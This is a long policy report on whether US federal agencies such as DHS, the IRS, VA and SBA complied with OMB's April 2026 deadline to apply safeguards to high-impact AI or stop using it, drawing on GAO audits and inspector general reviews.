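If CBP had completed all the safeguards, it could have kept using the tool under the old label, so relabelling it did not prevent a shutdown. Relabelling did free CBP from having to continue the monitoring and update the impact assessment. If some safeguards were unfinished, the new label removed CBP's duty to stop using the tool.

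Once CBP had relabelled the tool, OMB's form no longer required the deleted answers. But agencies must normally publish a justification for each determination, so CBP's failure to give one is a more serious problem than the deleted answers.

DHS did explain its decision about the Consular Consolidated Database. Officers at US Citizenship and Immigration Services use the database to screen visa applications, with face recognition to detect fraud. DHS wrote that it works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. An auditor could check this claim by looking for applicants whom officers refused because of a face match alone. Nobody can check the reasoning behind the decision on the traveler tool until CBP publishes it.

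DHS changed one label in the other direction, upgrading Answer Engine, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which checks airline passengers. DHS gave no reason for the upgrade but described the safeguards. TSA began using the tool on June 11, so it has no grace period under either reading of the deadline.

DHS answered that an appeal process was "not applicable" to Answer Engine. Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being kept off a flight or detained. The memo requires an appeal only "when appropriate", which gives DHS some discretion, but an appeal seems appropriate for a passenger who misses a flight because of an AI error.

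#### The translation tool

ICE developed a translation tool with Microsoft Azure and uses it in immigration interviews. DHS listed the tool as "pre-deployment" in January, but the updated entry gives a start date of June 2025. If that date is right, ICE had already been using the tool for about seven months by January.

Even if the tool only began a pilot in June 2025, DHS should have listed it as a pilot in January. Listing it as pre-deployment also limited what the public could learn, because DHS did not have to answer questions about safeguards for tools at that stage. A reader looking for deployed high-impact systems with missing safeguards would not have found it.

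A tool that mistranslates a date or the name of a town can easily affect the outcome of an interview, because the applicant may appear to contradict an earlier statement. OMB presumes that AI translation is high-impact when the conversation directly informs an agency's decision. In 2024, DHS described another tool, CBP Translate, as intended for informal conversations, but it can't describe a tool for immigration interviews that way.

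Bowman praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE takes to reduce them. He also said ICE had hidden the tool from the public, "intentionally or not". The entry is evidence that ICE had safeguards in place by the time of the update, but not that it had them on April 3.

#### AskTSA

DHS deleted its entry for AskTSA without explanation. The tool had been helping TSA's customer service staff sort questions and summarise complaints since December 2024.

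DHS may have moved AskTSA to its separate list of common commercial uses, or decided the tool no longer belonged in the inventory. If TSA stopped using it, the next annual inventory should list it as retired. Nothing in FedScoop's description suggests the tool was a principal basis for decisions about travellers, so the halt requirement probably did not apply. But if DHS deleted a high-impact tool's entry in the same way, the public could not tell whether the department had switched the tool off or only stopped listing it.

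### What ran between April and July

Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that there should be "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July to tools that had lacked information about safeguards. DHS did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

Mobile Fortify and the translation tool probably ran throughout, since DHS lists both as deployed and records no break in their use, though a short pause might not appear in the inventory. The licence plate tool may have run at full scale, as a smaller trial, or not at all for part of that time.

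Whether any of this broke the rule depends on when DHS finished the safeguards, and the form has no field for that date. DHS should have the answer in its files. The official who accepts the risk must sign each impact assessment, and a signature dated before April 3 would be good evidence that the assessment was complete in time. The chief AI officer's certifications could provide similar evidence for pilots.

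DHS may have finished the work by April 3 and published it late because of the partial government shutdown. But if the shutdown kept staff from updating a spreadsheet, it may also have kept them from finishing impact assessments. The rule had no exception for such delays, so DHS would then have had to stop using the tools that lacked safeguards or waive those safeguards on grounds other than lateness.

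Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards for transparency. According to EconoTimes, their concern is a lack of detail about the risks and effects of particular systems. By contrast, GAO found in February that the January inventory contained the required information.

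Both can be right, because an agency can answer every required question and still reveal very little. ICE did this when it reported "sufficient" monitoring of Mobile Fortify without giving any results. GAO's finding also came before DHS relabelled the traveler tool without giving a reason. That relabelling is the clearest support for the charge that DHS fell short of the administration's own standards. The January inventory was at least more complete than some earlier ones, since a 2025 inspector general report found that DHS had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system.

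### The directive that lets DHS waive its own rules

DHS also has its own AI policy, Directive 139-08. The department issued the first version in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. A revised version took effect in September 2026 and lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

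One of those prohibitions bars DHS from improperly using AI to watch or track people systematically or on a large scale, or to predict people's emotions or future behaviour. DHS kept this text almost unchanged. ExecutiveGov reported that the 2025 version also prohibited improper profiling and discrimination based on race, national origin and other characteristics.

Any waiver under the directive must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Vought's memo is government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer should still need a waiver under the memo to keep a high-impact tool running without safeguards. The directive came too late to excuse anything DHS did between April and July.

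The clause matters more for the department's own prohibitions, because Vought's memo doesn't ban any particular use of AI. A surveillance system could have every safeguard in the memo and still break the directive. If the chief AI officer waived the prohibition, the memo would not stop DHS from using the system, although the Constitution and privacy law would still apply.

Bowman told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer can lift a prohibition indefinitely, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public. The directive is looser in these respects than Vought's memo, under which waivers lapse unless the officer renews them and agencies must normally publish a summary.

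Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accepts that the text contains a limit but doubts that it will restrain anyone. She said that a capable chief AI officer could write a justification that "explains away any tension with other policies". This is a serious weakness, since the official who wants the waiver may also be the one who decides whether it is consistent with the law. The department's border, disaster and airport duties could justify a short waiver in an emergency, with a review afterwards, but they do not explain why the clause has no time limit.

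DHS could also avoid the ban without a waiver. The ban covers only "improper" monitoring, so an official who considers a surveillance programme proper may conclude that it was never prohibited.

In September, ICE awarded a contract that may test both the prohibition and the clause. It agreed to pay Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that if the company uses AI for this work, ICE will assess whether that use is consistent with the directive. If ICE found it inconsistent, the chief AI officer could waive the prohibition. But if the AI's output became a principal basis for deciding whom to investigate or detain, ICE would still need to apply the safeguards in Vought's memo, or get a separate waiver from them, before using the system.

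## Audits by the Government Accountability Office

Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can compare an agency's internal list of AI uses with its published inventory and ask officials why a tool is missing. But no published GAO report has tested whether agencies switch off AI that lacks the required safeguards. GAO has mostly checked the inventories, and its findings affect how far anyone can rely on them.

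### How an audit works

GAO's audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury Department's tax agency, followed the usual steps. Two members of Congress asked for it. The auditors then chose the rules and standards they would apply, which in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included federal law, OMB's guidance, the IRS's own policy and GAO's own framework of good practice. They compared the agency's inventories from 2022 to 2025, checked them for blank fields, inconsistent dates and missing tools, and interviewed the officials responsible. The IRS commented on a draft before GAO published the report with eight recommendations.

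GAO lists a recommendation as "open" until it has confirmed that the agency acted. In a July 2026 letter to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), GAO reported that agencies had carried out 77 percent of the recommendations it made five years earlier, and DHS 86 percent. But five years is a long time for AI rules, given that OMB replaced its first memo after about a year.

An audit's criteria also limit what it can find. If auditors measure an agency's inventory against OMB's reporting instructions, they learn whether the agency filled it in properly, but not whether the agency should have turned off one of the listed tools.

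### The 2023 review and the plans to retire AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. About 200 were in use. Five agencies gave complete information for every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some entries omitted the project's stage, so readers couldn't tell whether a system was running and could be switched off. Two agencies had listed tools that they later decided were not AI.

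GAO published this review in December 2023, three months before OMB first wrote the halt requirement. But Trump's 2020 executive order already required something weaker, that agencies plan how to fix or retire unsuitable AI. Three years after Trump signed the order, GAO found that ten agencies had not finished their plans, and it recommended that each complete one.

This is the closest GAO has come to auditing a duty to switch AI off. By the summer of 2024, none of the ten had satisfied it:

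| Agency | What it had told GAO by mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| Commerce | It would review its inventory and finish by December 30, 2024 |
| Education | It was developing guidance, with no completion date |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It had put a governance plan into effect, but it sent no documents |
| General Services Administration | It expected to finish by September 30, 2024 |
| Health and Human Services | No update |
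| Homeland Security | A working group was revising policies, with completion due by January 31, 2025 |
| Interior | It would have a process for retiring noncompliant AI by January 15, 2025 |
| NASA | It expected to finish in December 2024 |
| Office of Personnel Management | No update |
| Treasury | It had taken some steps and would publish a plan under OMB's 2024 memo |

Even a full set of plans would be weak evidence of enforcement, because an agency could satisfy GAO's recommendation by producing a plan, without retiring any tools.

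GAO's status notes, which run to August 2024, show four of the review's 35 recommendations closed as implemented and 31 still open. The open ones included all 15 recommendations that agencies correct their inventories. The four closed ones had little to do with controlling AI that agencies were using, and two of them concerned programmes that rotate federal staff between jobs.

An agency may have acted on a recommendation that GAO still lists as open. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't send GAO a copy, and the Department of Transportation sent one prepared under the previous year's instructions. The count has probably changed, because agencies have published two more rounds of inventories since GAO wrote most of these notes.

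One of the 15 inventory recommendations was for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). VA agreed with it and gave GAO its 2023 inventory, but GAO kept the recommendation open because it found that required information was still missing. GAO recorded this status before VA's April 2026 update, which is the sort of correction GAO had asked for.

GAO has also testified to Congress about VA's AI. In that testimony, it summarised an earlier report and its own general advice on good practice. It did not run new tests of VA's tools.

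### Tools missing from the tax agency's list

The IRS audit shows that an agency can follow every instruction and still leave more than half of its active AI uses out of its public inventory. As of June 2025, the IRS had 126 active uses on its internal list, 77 of them still in development. It did not have to publish 65 of the 126, because they were either too sensitive or exempt research.

Leaving these 65 off the public list was lawful, and OMB's safeguards don't apply to most research. GAO also found tools missing from the internal list, which was a more serious problem. The IRS unit that investigates tax crimes had several AI tools, supplied by contractors, that gather information online to help build criminal cases. None of them was on the internal list, although IRS policy required staff to record every use of AI there.

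GAO did not determine whether the tools were high-impact. They might well be, because OMB presumes that several kinds of law enforcement AI are high-impact, including tools that monitor social media. If the officials who oversee AI at the IRS don't know about a tool, they can't require an impact assessment for it or order staff to stop using it.

The investigators knew about the IRS's rules for AI but not that the rules covered tools bought from contractors. They also found OMB's 2024 instructions unclear on commercial products, and said they might have left tools off the list to keep sensitive details within law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses. GAO suggested giving each sensitive tool a brief entry on the main list and putting the details on a separate, restricted one.

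The IRS had made a similar mistake with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials told GAO they hadn't known that the company was using AI. There may be more such cases, because in May 2025 the agency's purchasing office had not searched its existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined. The IRS already had software with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts, but the office did not plan to use it for this.

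GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the entries that did make the list. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10 percent lacked a status or a stage of development.

One IRS entry combined three uses of the same tool. The IRS built it to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it to pick returns they suspected were noncompliant. GAO wanted separate entries, partly so that the IRS could judge whether each use was high-impact. The IRS disagreed because all three uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument because OMB's rule applies to each use separately. The tool may need no safeguards when it selects returns for research, but all of them when it helps decide whom to audit for suspected noncompliance.

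Staff cuts made these problems harder to fix. The team that oversees AI at the IRS lost more than three-quarters of its staff in early 2025 and suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries. In March 2025, the IRS also suspended its central reviews of AI uses while it waited for new federal guidance. It resumed expert review for high-impact uses in February 2026, two months before OMB's deadline.

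#### Why the tax agency stopped using some tools

The auditors also recorded why the IRS had paused or retired some of its AI, which the public inventory doesn't explain:

- The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff and two support contracts. The officer then paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 projects.
- The IRS cancelled the contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it. Staff who used the tool said it had advantages over the one that remained.
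- The IRS retired two tools for digitising paper tax forms and two for modernising old computer code after it paused its technology projects to reassess them.

None of these reasons involves a missing safeguard. Most of the projects were probably not high-impact, so the halt requirement would not have applied to them.

GAO published the audit on March 24, 2026, ten days before the April 3 deadline, and took its figures from a June 2025 list. The audit therefore can't show whether the IRS had its safeguards in place at the deadline or stopped using any tool that lacked them. The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations, which include checking inventory entries more thoroughly and telling staff clearly which tools belong on the list.

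### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to and advises small companies, published no AI inventory until March 12, 2026. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* mostly covers how AI might help with government contracts and research grants, but the auditors also asked why the inventories were missing.

In 2021, the Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. From 2021 to 2023, SBA officials mistakenly believed they had no AI to report because they hadn't asked about AI outside the chief information officer's own office.

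GAO did not catch the mistake in its 2023 review. SBA was one of three agencies that reported having no AI, according to Federal News Network, and GAO included that answer in its results. GAO found the fraud tool only when it later examined SBA alone. A review of many agencies at once can easily miss a system that an agency has overlooked, because the auditors start with what each agency tells them.

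SBA had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024 and promised on its website to release a public version by that December. Officials could not tell GAO why the agency never published it, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

In March 2025, the Small Business Administration (SBA) paused all its AI, the broadest stop in these audits. By then, all 21 of its AI uses had been paused or decommissioned, or had never gone into service. The pause was still in effect in April 2026, except for seven small pilots and early projects.

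Small Business Administration officials told GAO that they paused all of the agency's AI to check it against recent executive orders and the priorities of a new chief information officer and chief AI officer. They did not say that any covered tool lacked a safeguard, so the pause doesn't count as enforcement of the halt requirement. It does show that a small agency can turn off its AI for more than a year while it rewrites its policies. This would be much harder at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where clinicians rely on some AI tools to treat patients.

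SBA's first public inventory was misleading in a different way. It gave 2025 "operational" dates for seven uses, so readers would reasonably have concluded that SBA was running seven AI systems during a supposed pause. Officials told GAO that all seven were in early development and had no end users. OMB's form may be part of the reason, because it uses the same date field for pilots.

GAO's only recommendation was that SBA establish procedures for reporting its AI and put someone in charge of them. SBA agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. GAO cannot force SBA to act, but a House bill would require SBA to carry out the recommendation and to send lawmakers a plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law.

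### Filled fields and working safeguards

In 2024, GAO found gaps in the DHS inventory. In February 2026, it found that the department's January inventory contained the required information. That is an improvement, and it appears to be what GAO had asked DHS to do in 2023. But EconoTimes pointed out that GAO did not establish whether the listed tools were accurate or how they affected people.

The finding doesn't mean that DHS reported having its safeguards in place. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, had listed the impact assessment for its Mobile Fortify app as unfinished, and that answer counts towards a complete inventory. An agency could therefore fill in every field correctly and still, after the deadline, be running systems it should have switched off.

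GAO also made its finding before the deadline and before the updated answers that FedScoop reported in July. The finding therefore can't show whether ICE had to stop using the app in April, or address the later criticism by Levinson-Waldman and Stafford.

Checking whether a safeguard works takes much more effort. Suppose the benefits agency with the fraud score reports that claimants can appeal. An auditor who checks only the field will see a "yes" even if appeals take a year. To test the appeal process, the auditor would need to sample held payments and find out whether those claimants knew they could appeal, how long a human reviewer took, and how often the reviewer released the money.

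In a 2024 audit of cybersecurity AI at DHS, GAO looked at the two cybersecurity uses listed in DHS's AI inventory and found that one was not AI. It then assessed the other, a tool that helps prevent DHS from sharing personal information unnecessarily, against 11 practices from GAO's own framework.

DHS had fully implemented four of the 11, including human supervision, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). But it had not ensured that the data used to develop the tool was reliable, and a completed inventory would not have shown this. DHS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and has since carried out the one on verifying its inventory entries.

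That audit was much more thorough than a check of fields, but it covered only one tool. GAO's framework is also advisory, and OMB's rule did not yet exist when GAO did the work, so DHS did not breach that rule by failing to fully implement seven of the framework's practices.

GAO asked about safeguards again at the Defense Department, which reported 378 AI uses in early 2026 but has no public inventory. For its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output.

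These answers are worrying, particularly the three about monitoring. But the ten uses GAO selected can't represent all 378, and GAO asked about the department's own principles. Some of the uses it examined, such as automatic target recognition, probably belong to national security systems, which OMB's memo doesn't cover.

### Gaps in OMB's privacy guidance

An agency could put every required safeguard in place and still miss a serious risk if OMB's guidance is incomplete. GAO (2026), a report dated March 26, eight days before the deadline, examined whether the guidance has such gaps on privacy. GAO asked a panel of experts what could go wrong when agencies use AI and why those problems are hard to prevent, then compared their answers with OMB's guidance.

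The experts warned, for example, that AI can expose personal information contained in raw data. OMB tells agencies to address privacy but doesn't specify which known risks to consider, according to GAO's summary reprinted by the trade magazine HSToday. Of the ten challenges GAO drew from the panel, OMB had addressed two: the need for skilled staff and the difficulty of expanding AI use with privacy protections in place. It had not fully addressed the other eight, which include a lack of suitable technology and the loss of performance when an agency removes data to protect privacy.

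Without more detailed guidance, two agencies could assess the privacy effects of similar tools differently and both claim to have complied. Agencies must halt a tool mostly when a safeguard is missing, so an assessment that overlooked the main danger would still help keep the tool running. OMB can argue that agencies know their own data best and that a fixed list of risks would soon be out of date. GAO's two recommendations allow for this view, since OMB could satisfy them by updating its guidance or by helping agencies share what they have learned. OMB did not comment on the draft.

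### What an audit of the halt requirement would take

GAO's other recent work on AI doesn't show whether agencies switch off systems that break the rules. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers generative AI at 11 agencies, whose AI uses of all kinds had risen from 571 to 1,110 in a year. In September 2025, GAO listed 94 federal AI requirements but did not test whether agencies met them. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is about purchasing.

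Timing explains part of this. The IRS audit took 23 months and the SBA audit took 20. If GAO had begun an audit of the halt requirement the day after the April 2026 deadline and worked at the same pace, it would publish between December 2027 and March 2028. GAO could have started after the first deadline, in December 2024, but OMB replaced the rule four months later, so the auditors would have had to change their criteria partway through.

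GAO has already used most of the methods it would need to audit the halt requirement. At the IRS it compared internal and public lists, at DHS it examined the practices behind a single tool, and at SBA it asked officials why they had stopped using their AI. Auditors could sample high-impact tools in use just before April 3, 2026, and ask for the signed impact assessments, waivers and pilot certifications. Where a tool had none of these, they could check its usage logs for the days after that date. Continued use would be strong evidence of a breach, and a gap in the logs would be equally strong evidence of enforcement if an email showed that the missing assessment was the reason.

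GAO would also need the agencies to cooperate, and some have recently refused. It spent 18 months examining how the Department of Government Efficiency handled sensitive data at several agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that SBA and VA did not engage with the audit and that four other agencies gave incomplete information. GAO could not determine whether the public's data had been protected. If VA responded the same way to an audit of the halt requirement, GAO would have no records for almost half of the government's high-impact AI.

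## Inspections by inspectors general

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside individual agencies, can ask for the files behind an inventory entry. Since early 2025, inspectors at five agencies have examined their agencies' controls on AI. They found tools in use without required safeguards or approvals, in at least one case months after the April 2026 deadline. But no recommendation that the inspectors or the press have described would have required an agency to switch off a tool for lacking OMB's safeguards, and there is no sign that any of the five agencies switched one off in response.

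### Missing security approvals at Agriculture

Between July 2025 and March 2026, inspectors at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General (OIG) checked whether each of the 82 AI uses listed as operational in the department's 2024 inventory had an authorization to operate. According to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published on May 12, 2026, 73 had gone into operation without one. Two of the other nine lacked some of the required paperwork.

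To grant an authorization, a senior official reviews the evidence on a system's security, asks for any changes and accepts the remaining risk. The department's own regulations require authorization before a system starts operating, so none of the 73 should have been running.

This rule is different from OMB's, whose minimum practices don't include an authorization to operate. The department requires an authorization for harmless tools as well as consequential ones. The 73 uses therefore can't be counted as 73 breaches of the halt requirement. The department may also have retired some of them since it compiled the 2024 list.

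In a separate check on OMB's rule, the inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested a significant effect on people's rights, health, safety or access to government services, and asked for the analysis showing whether each one was high-impact. The chief information officer's office had not carried out or documented those analyses as required. Eight hand-picked cases can't show how common this was among all 82 uses, but they probably weren't exceptions, because the office also said it had not updated or written any policies to deal with AI.

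The inspectors then checked the department against seven requirements in Vought's memo. The department had met four, such as appointing a chief AI officer and publishing an inventory, but had missed three, including the requirement to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI by April 3, 2026. This is the clearest official finding that a department missed the deadline. The inspectors finished their fieldwork in March, so they may not have checked again on April 3, but they discussed the results with officials on April 23 and the department agreed with the finding.

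The inspectors did not name a high-impact tool that was running without safeguards. They could hardly have named one among the eight uses they sampled, because the department had not established which of those were high-impact. An agency that labels its tools carefully is therefore in a worse position than one that doesn't, because it has a list of tools it must fix or switch off by a certain date. An agency that doesn't label its tools carefully has broken a more general duty, and nobody can say which of its tools should stop.

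The inspectors attributed the failures to a process that "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls". They also couldn't confirm that the list of 82 was complete, because the department compiles it by asking staff once a year to report their own uses. Staff could be using AI tools that the technology office doesn't know about.

None of the inspectors' four recommendations was to turn anything off. The department agreed to all four and gave USDA OIG these dates:

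| What the department agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|
| Add an AI checklist to technology purchases, to keep the inventory up to date | June 30, 2026 |
| Require an impact assessment template for every AI use | September 30, 2026 |
| Review its technology policies and update them where needed | December 31, 2026 |
| Create a process for checking the security approval and impact of systems that add AI | December 31, 2026 |

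The first and last of these leave gaps. A checklist for purchases would miss tools that staff built or already had. The department's security plan covers systems that already have an authorization and new systems that need one, but the 73 uses are neither authorized nor new. The inspectors' condition for closing that recommendation mentions "existing systems", so the final process may include them. But the department did not say it would suspend the 73 uses while it worked on their approvals.

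### Unfinished impact assessments at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has its own watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which reported on the agency's AI on September 28, 2026, almost six months after the deadline. The IRS had still not assessed the risks of some of its AI uses, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

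TIGTA recommended that the IRS follow OMB's requirements for high-impact AI. The IRS agreed and said that by November 2026 it would "complete AI impact assessments" for the high-impact tools it had already deployed (Bracken 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

This reply is close to an admission that the IRS was breaking the rule. In September, the IRS was using high-impact tools whose impact assessments it still had to complete. Unless it had waived that requirement for each tool, it should have stopped using them in April until the assessments were ready. A more generous reading is that "complete" means improving existing assessments, since TIGTA found that some of them documented the testing of data better than others. Bracken does not mention any waivers or pauses.

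The long suspension of central AI reviews at the IRS may partly explain the delay, but under Vought's memo it isn't a valid reason to keep a tool running.

TIGTA also examined the evidence of testing in five cases. One had documents describing the procedures, and the other four had no testing documents. Managers said staff had checked the data, but that they had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks.

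If the managers are right, taxpayers may be safer than the files suggest. But nobody else can repeat or review an undocumented test. Vought's memo also requires agencies to document the minimum practices. The IRS said it had already adopted TIGTA's separate recommendation on standard data checks.

TIGTA's recommendation to follow OMB's requirements arguably included the duty to stop noncompliant uses, since stopping them is one of the requirements. The IRS responded with a plan to finish the assessments, and Bracken does not report that TIGTA objected.

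### Chatbots in veterans' health care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said in April that it had complied, but its claim did not cover two chatbots that its clinicians use, because VA had not labelled them high-impact. The chatbots are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both are general-purpose tools, but VA lets staff enter patient information into them. A clinician can paste in an appointment transcript, ask for a clinical note and copy the result into the patient's medical record.

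VA cannot measure how often staff use AI chatbots for clinical work. The best evidence comes from 135 prompts (written instructions for the chatbots) that staff had shared in an internal app. In June, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) classed 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. An internal discussion site about VA GPT had nearly 11,000 active users over 90 days, though many may never have used the chatbot for a patient.

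#### How VA classified the chatbots

By contrast, VA labels a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact and applies safeguards to it, including testing before deployment and human oversight. The scribe, which VA is piloting, listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. The inspectors found that most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job.

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and emphasised the individual user's responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot writes new text. They cited outside research that found a 1.5 percent rate of hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, in AI-written clinical documents. The researchers considered 44 percent of the hallucinations major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment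 if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information. Those rates may not apply to VA's chatbots, but VA has no rates of its own.

VA's defence is that a person always decides. FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* quotes its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, as saying that clinicians "only use AI as a support tool". This defence is reasonable when the doctor has just seen the patient and can correct a draft from memory, but weaker when a doctor treats the same patient six months later and has only the note to go by. Human oversight alone also doesn't exempt a tool from the government's rules.

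A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify than a scribe because the same tool may draft both meeting agendas and discharge summaries. But OMB's rule applies to each use, so VA could have labelled clinical note-writing as high-impact without restricting the chatbot's other uses. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for their review. They stated that this use was not high-impact because they did not rely on AI as the principal basis for decisions.

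VA does not appear to have formally determined that the chatbots were not high-impact, either. OMB presumes that AI for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular use is not. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that VA recorded no such determination for any of the 367 uses in its 2025 inventory. VA probably thought the presumption did not cover the chatbots, which would have left it with no determination to justify.

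#### No way to track the harm

The inspectors considered the risk serious enough to warn VA before they finished their review. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memo published on January 15, said that VA's health system had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI. The officials who introduced the chatbots for clinical use had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

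VA staff file about 180,000 reports a year in a system for medical errors and near misses. The inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the chatbots are safe, because the system had no category for AI and VA cannot tell which medical records a chatbot helped to write. If a chatbot left an allergy out of a summary and the patient then received the wrong drug, staff would probably report a medication error without knowing that AI was involved.

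#### What VA did instead of pausing

The inspectors did not recommend pausing the chatbots in either publication, and VA did not pause them. After the review, VA turned on web search in Copilot Chat, one of the chatbots. This may reduce errors caused by out-of-date information, but it doesn't replace the missing safeguards.

The inspectors recommended that VA define which clinical uses it allows, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, and add AI to its patient safety monitoring. VA agreed to the first "in principle" and to the other two in full. It set a target of April 2027 for all three, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact AI.

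VA's plan for the chatbots includes performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments, ongoing monitoring, training, and penalties for inappropriate use. These are largely the minimum practices for high-impact AI. VA may therefore come to treat clinical chatbots much that way, but clinicians can keep using them in the meantime.

The January memo led to some faster changes. VA added a patient safety representative to one of its AI committees, and the safety center planned to add an AI category to the error-reporting system.

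One VA leader told the inspectors that the approach was lighter because the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight". FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* connects this to the Trump administration's wider push to reduce oversight. In his memo, Vought does tell agencies to remove unnecessary requirements, as the inspectors acknowledged, but he also tells them to manage risk in proportion to the danger. An official who followed only the first instruction could sincerely believe he was carrying out OMB's policy.

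The inspectors stopped collecting evidence in February, two months before the deadline, so they could not have found that VA missed it. If they are right that clinical use of the chatbots is high-impact, VA has been required since April 3 to apply the safeguards, issue waivers or stop that use.

### The dispute over a loan fraud pilot

The Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). In an advisory published on September 28 (report 26-15), SBA's inspectors wrote that they believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Managers had told them that it did not, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

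OMB presumes that AI for detecting this kind of fraud is high-impact, which favors the inspectors' position. SBA needed a written determination to conclude otherwise. The inspectors found that SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, which makes it doubtful that managers followed one for this pilot.

The managers could still be right about the definition. If the software only suggests loans to look at, and investigators build each case from the original documents, its output may not be a principal basis for any decision. Whether they are right depends on what happens to borrowers after the software flags them.

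SBA (2026) announced in July that it had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers in five states from its small business and disaster loans. It had also referred more than 560,000 suspected fraudulent borrowers to the Treasury Department for collection. SBA did not say whether Palantir's software had picked out any of them. If the software did, officials could hardly have studied each file, and the managers' position would be hard to defend.

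SBA might have had a better argument under the exemption for certified pilots, but Bracken does not report that SBA used that exemption. The argument became much weaker on July 14, when SBA said it was "deploying" the software in a new phase that "formalizes" the pilot.

The inspectors did not recommend halting the programme, which SBA had been expanding for 11 weeks by the time they published their advisory. SBA accepted all six of their recommendations, which include collecting every AI use for the inventory and creating a process for identifying high-impact uses. That process might eventually lead SBA to classify the fraud software differently, but SBA did not agree to relabel it or add safeguards in the meantime.

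SBA's deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged in his reply that the agency had not met every OMB requirement. He said it was working on the necessary structures while balancing safety and privacy against innovation and operational needs.

SBA had also left the pilot out of its inventory and started it during what officials described to GAO as an agency-wide pause on AI. The pause was therefore probably less complete than it appeared, and the pilot may have mattered more to the public than anything in the inventory.

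### Late reporting at Homeland Security

In early 2025, the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported on the 66 AI uses that the department had initially left out of its reporting. DHS documented 13 uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. With a delay that long, a tool could run past a compliance deadline before the officials responsible for safeguards knew about it.

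The inspectors also found that DHS had "limited evidence" that the AI uses it did report complied with federal requirements, because neither the department nor its agencies had a formal process for checking the information in the inventory. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes this finding.

The inspectors' findings make DHS's own compliance figures less reassuring, including its December 2024 count of 24 compliant AI uses out of 29. The inspectors did not show that this count was wrong, and DHS may well have examined those 24 uses more carefully than the rest of its inventory. But the count still depends on the accuracy of the department's records.

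Two DHS offices responsible for catching problems were also struggling. The Privacy Office had no formal process for identifying which compliance reviews were due or tracking whether anyone finished them. A 2024 internal check found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office had drafted but not finalised a framework for assessing AI risks. The inspectors attributed the weak monitoring to a lack of resources.

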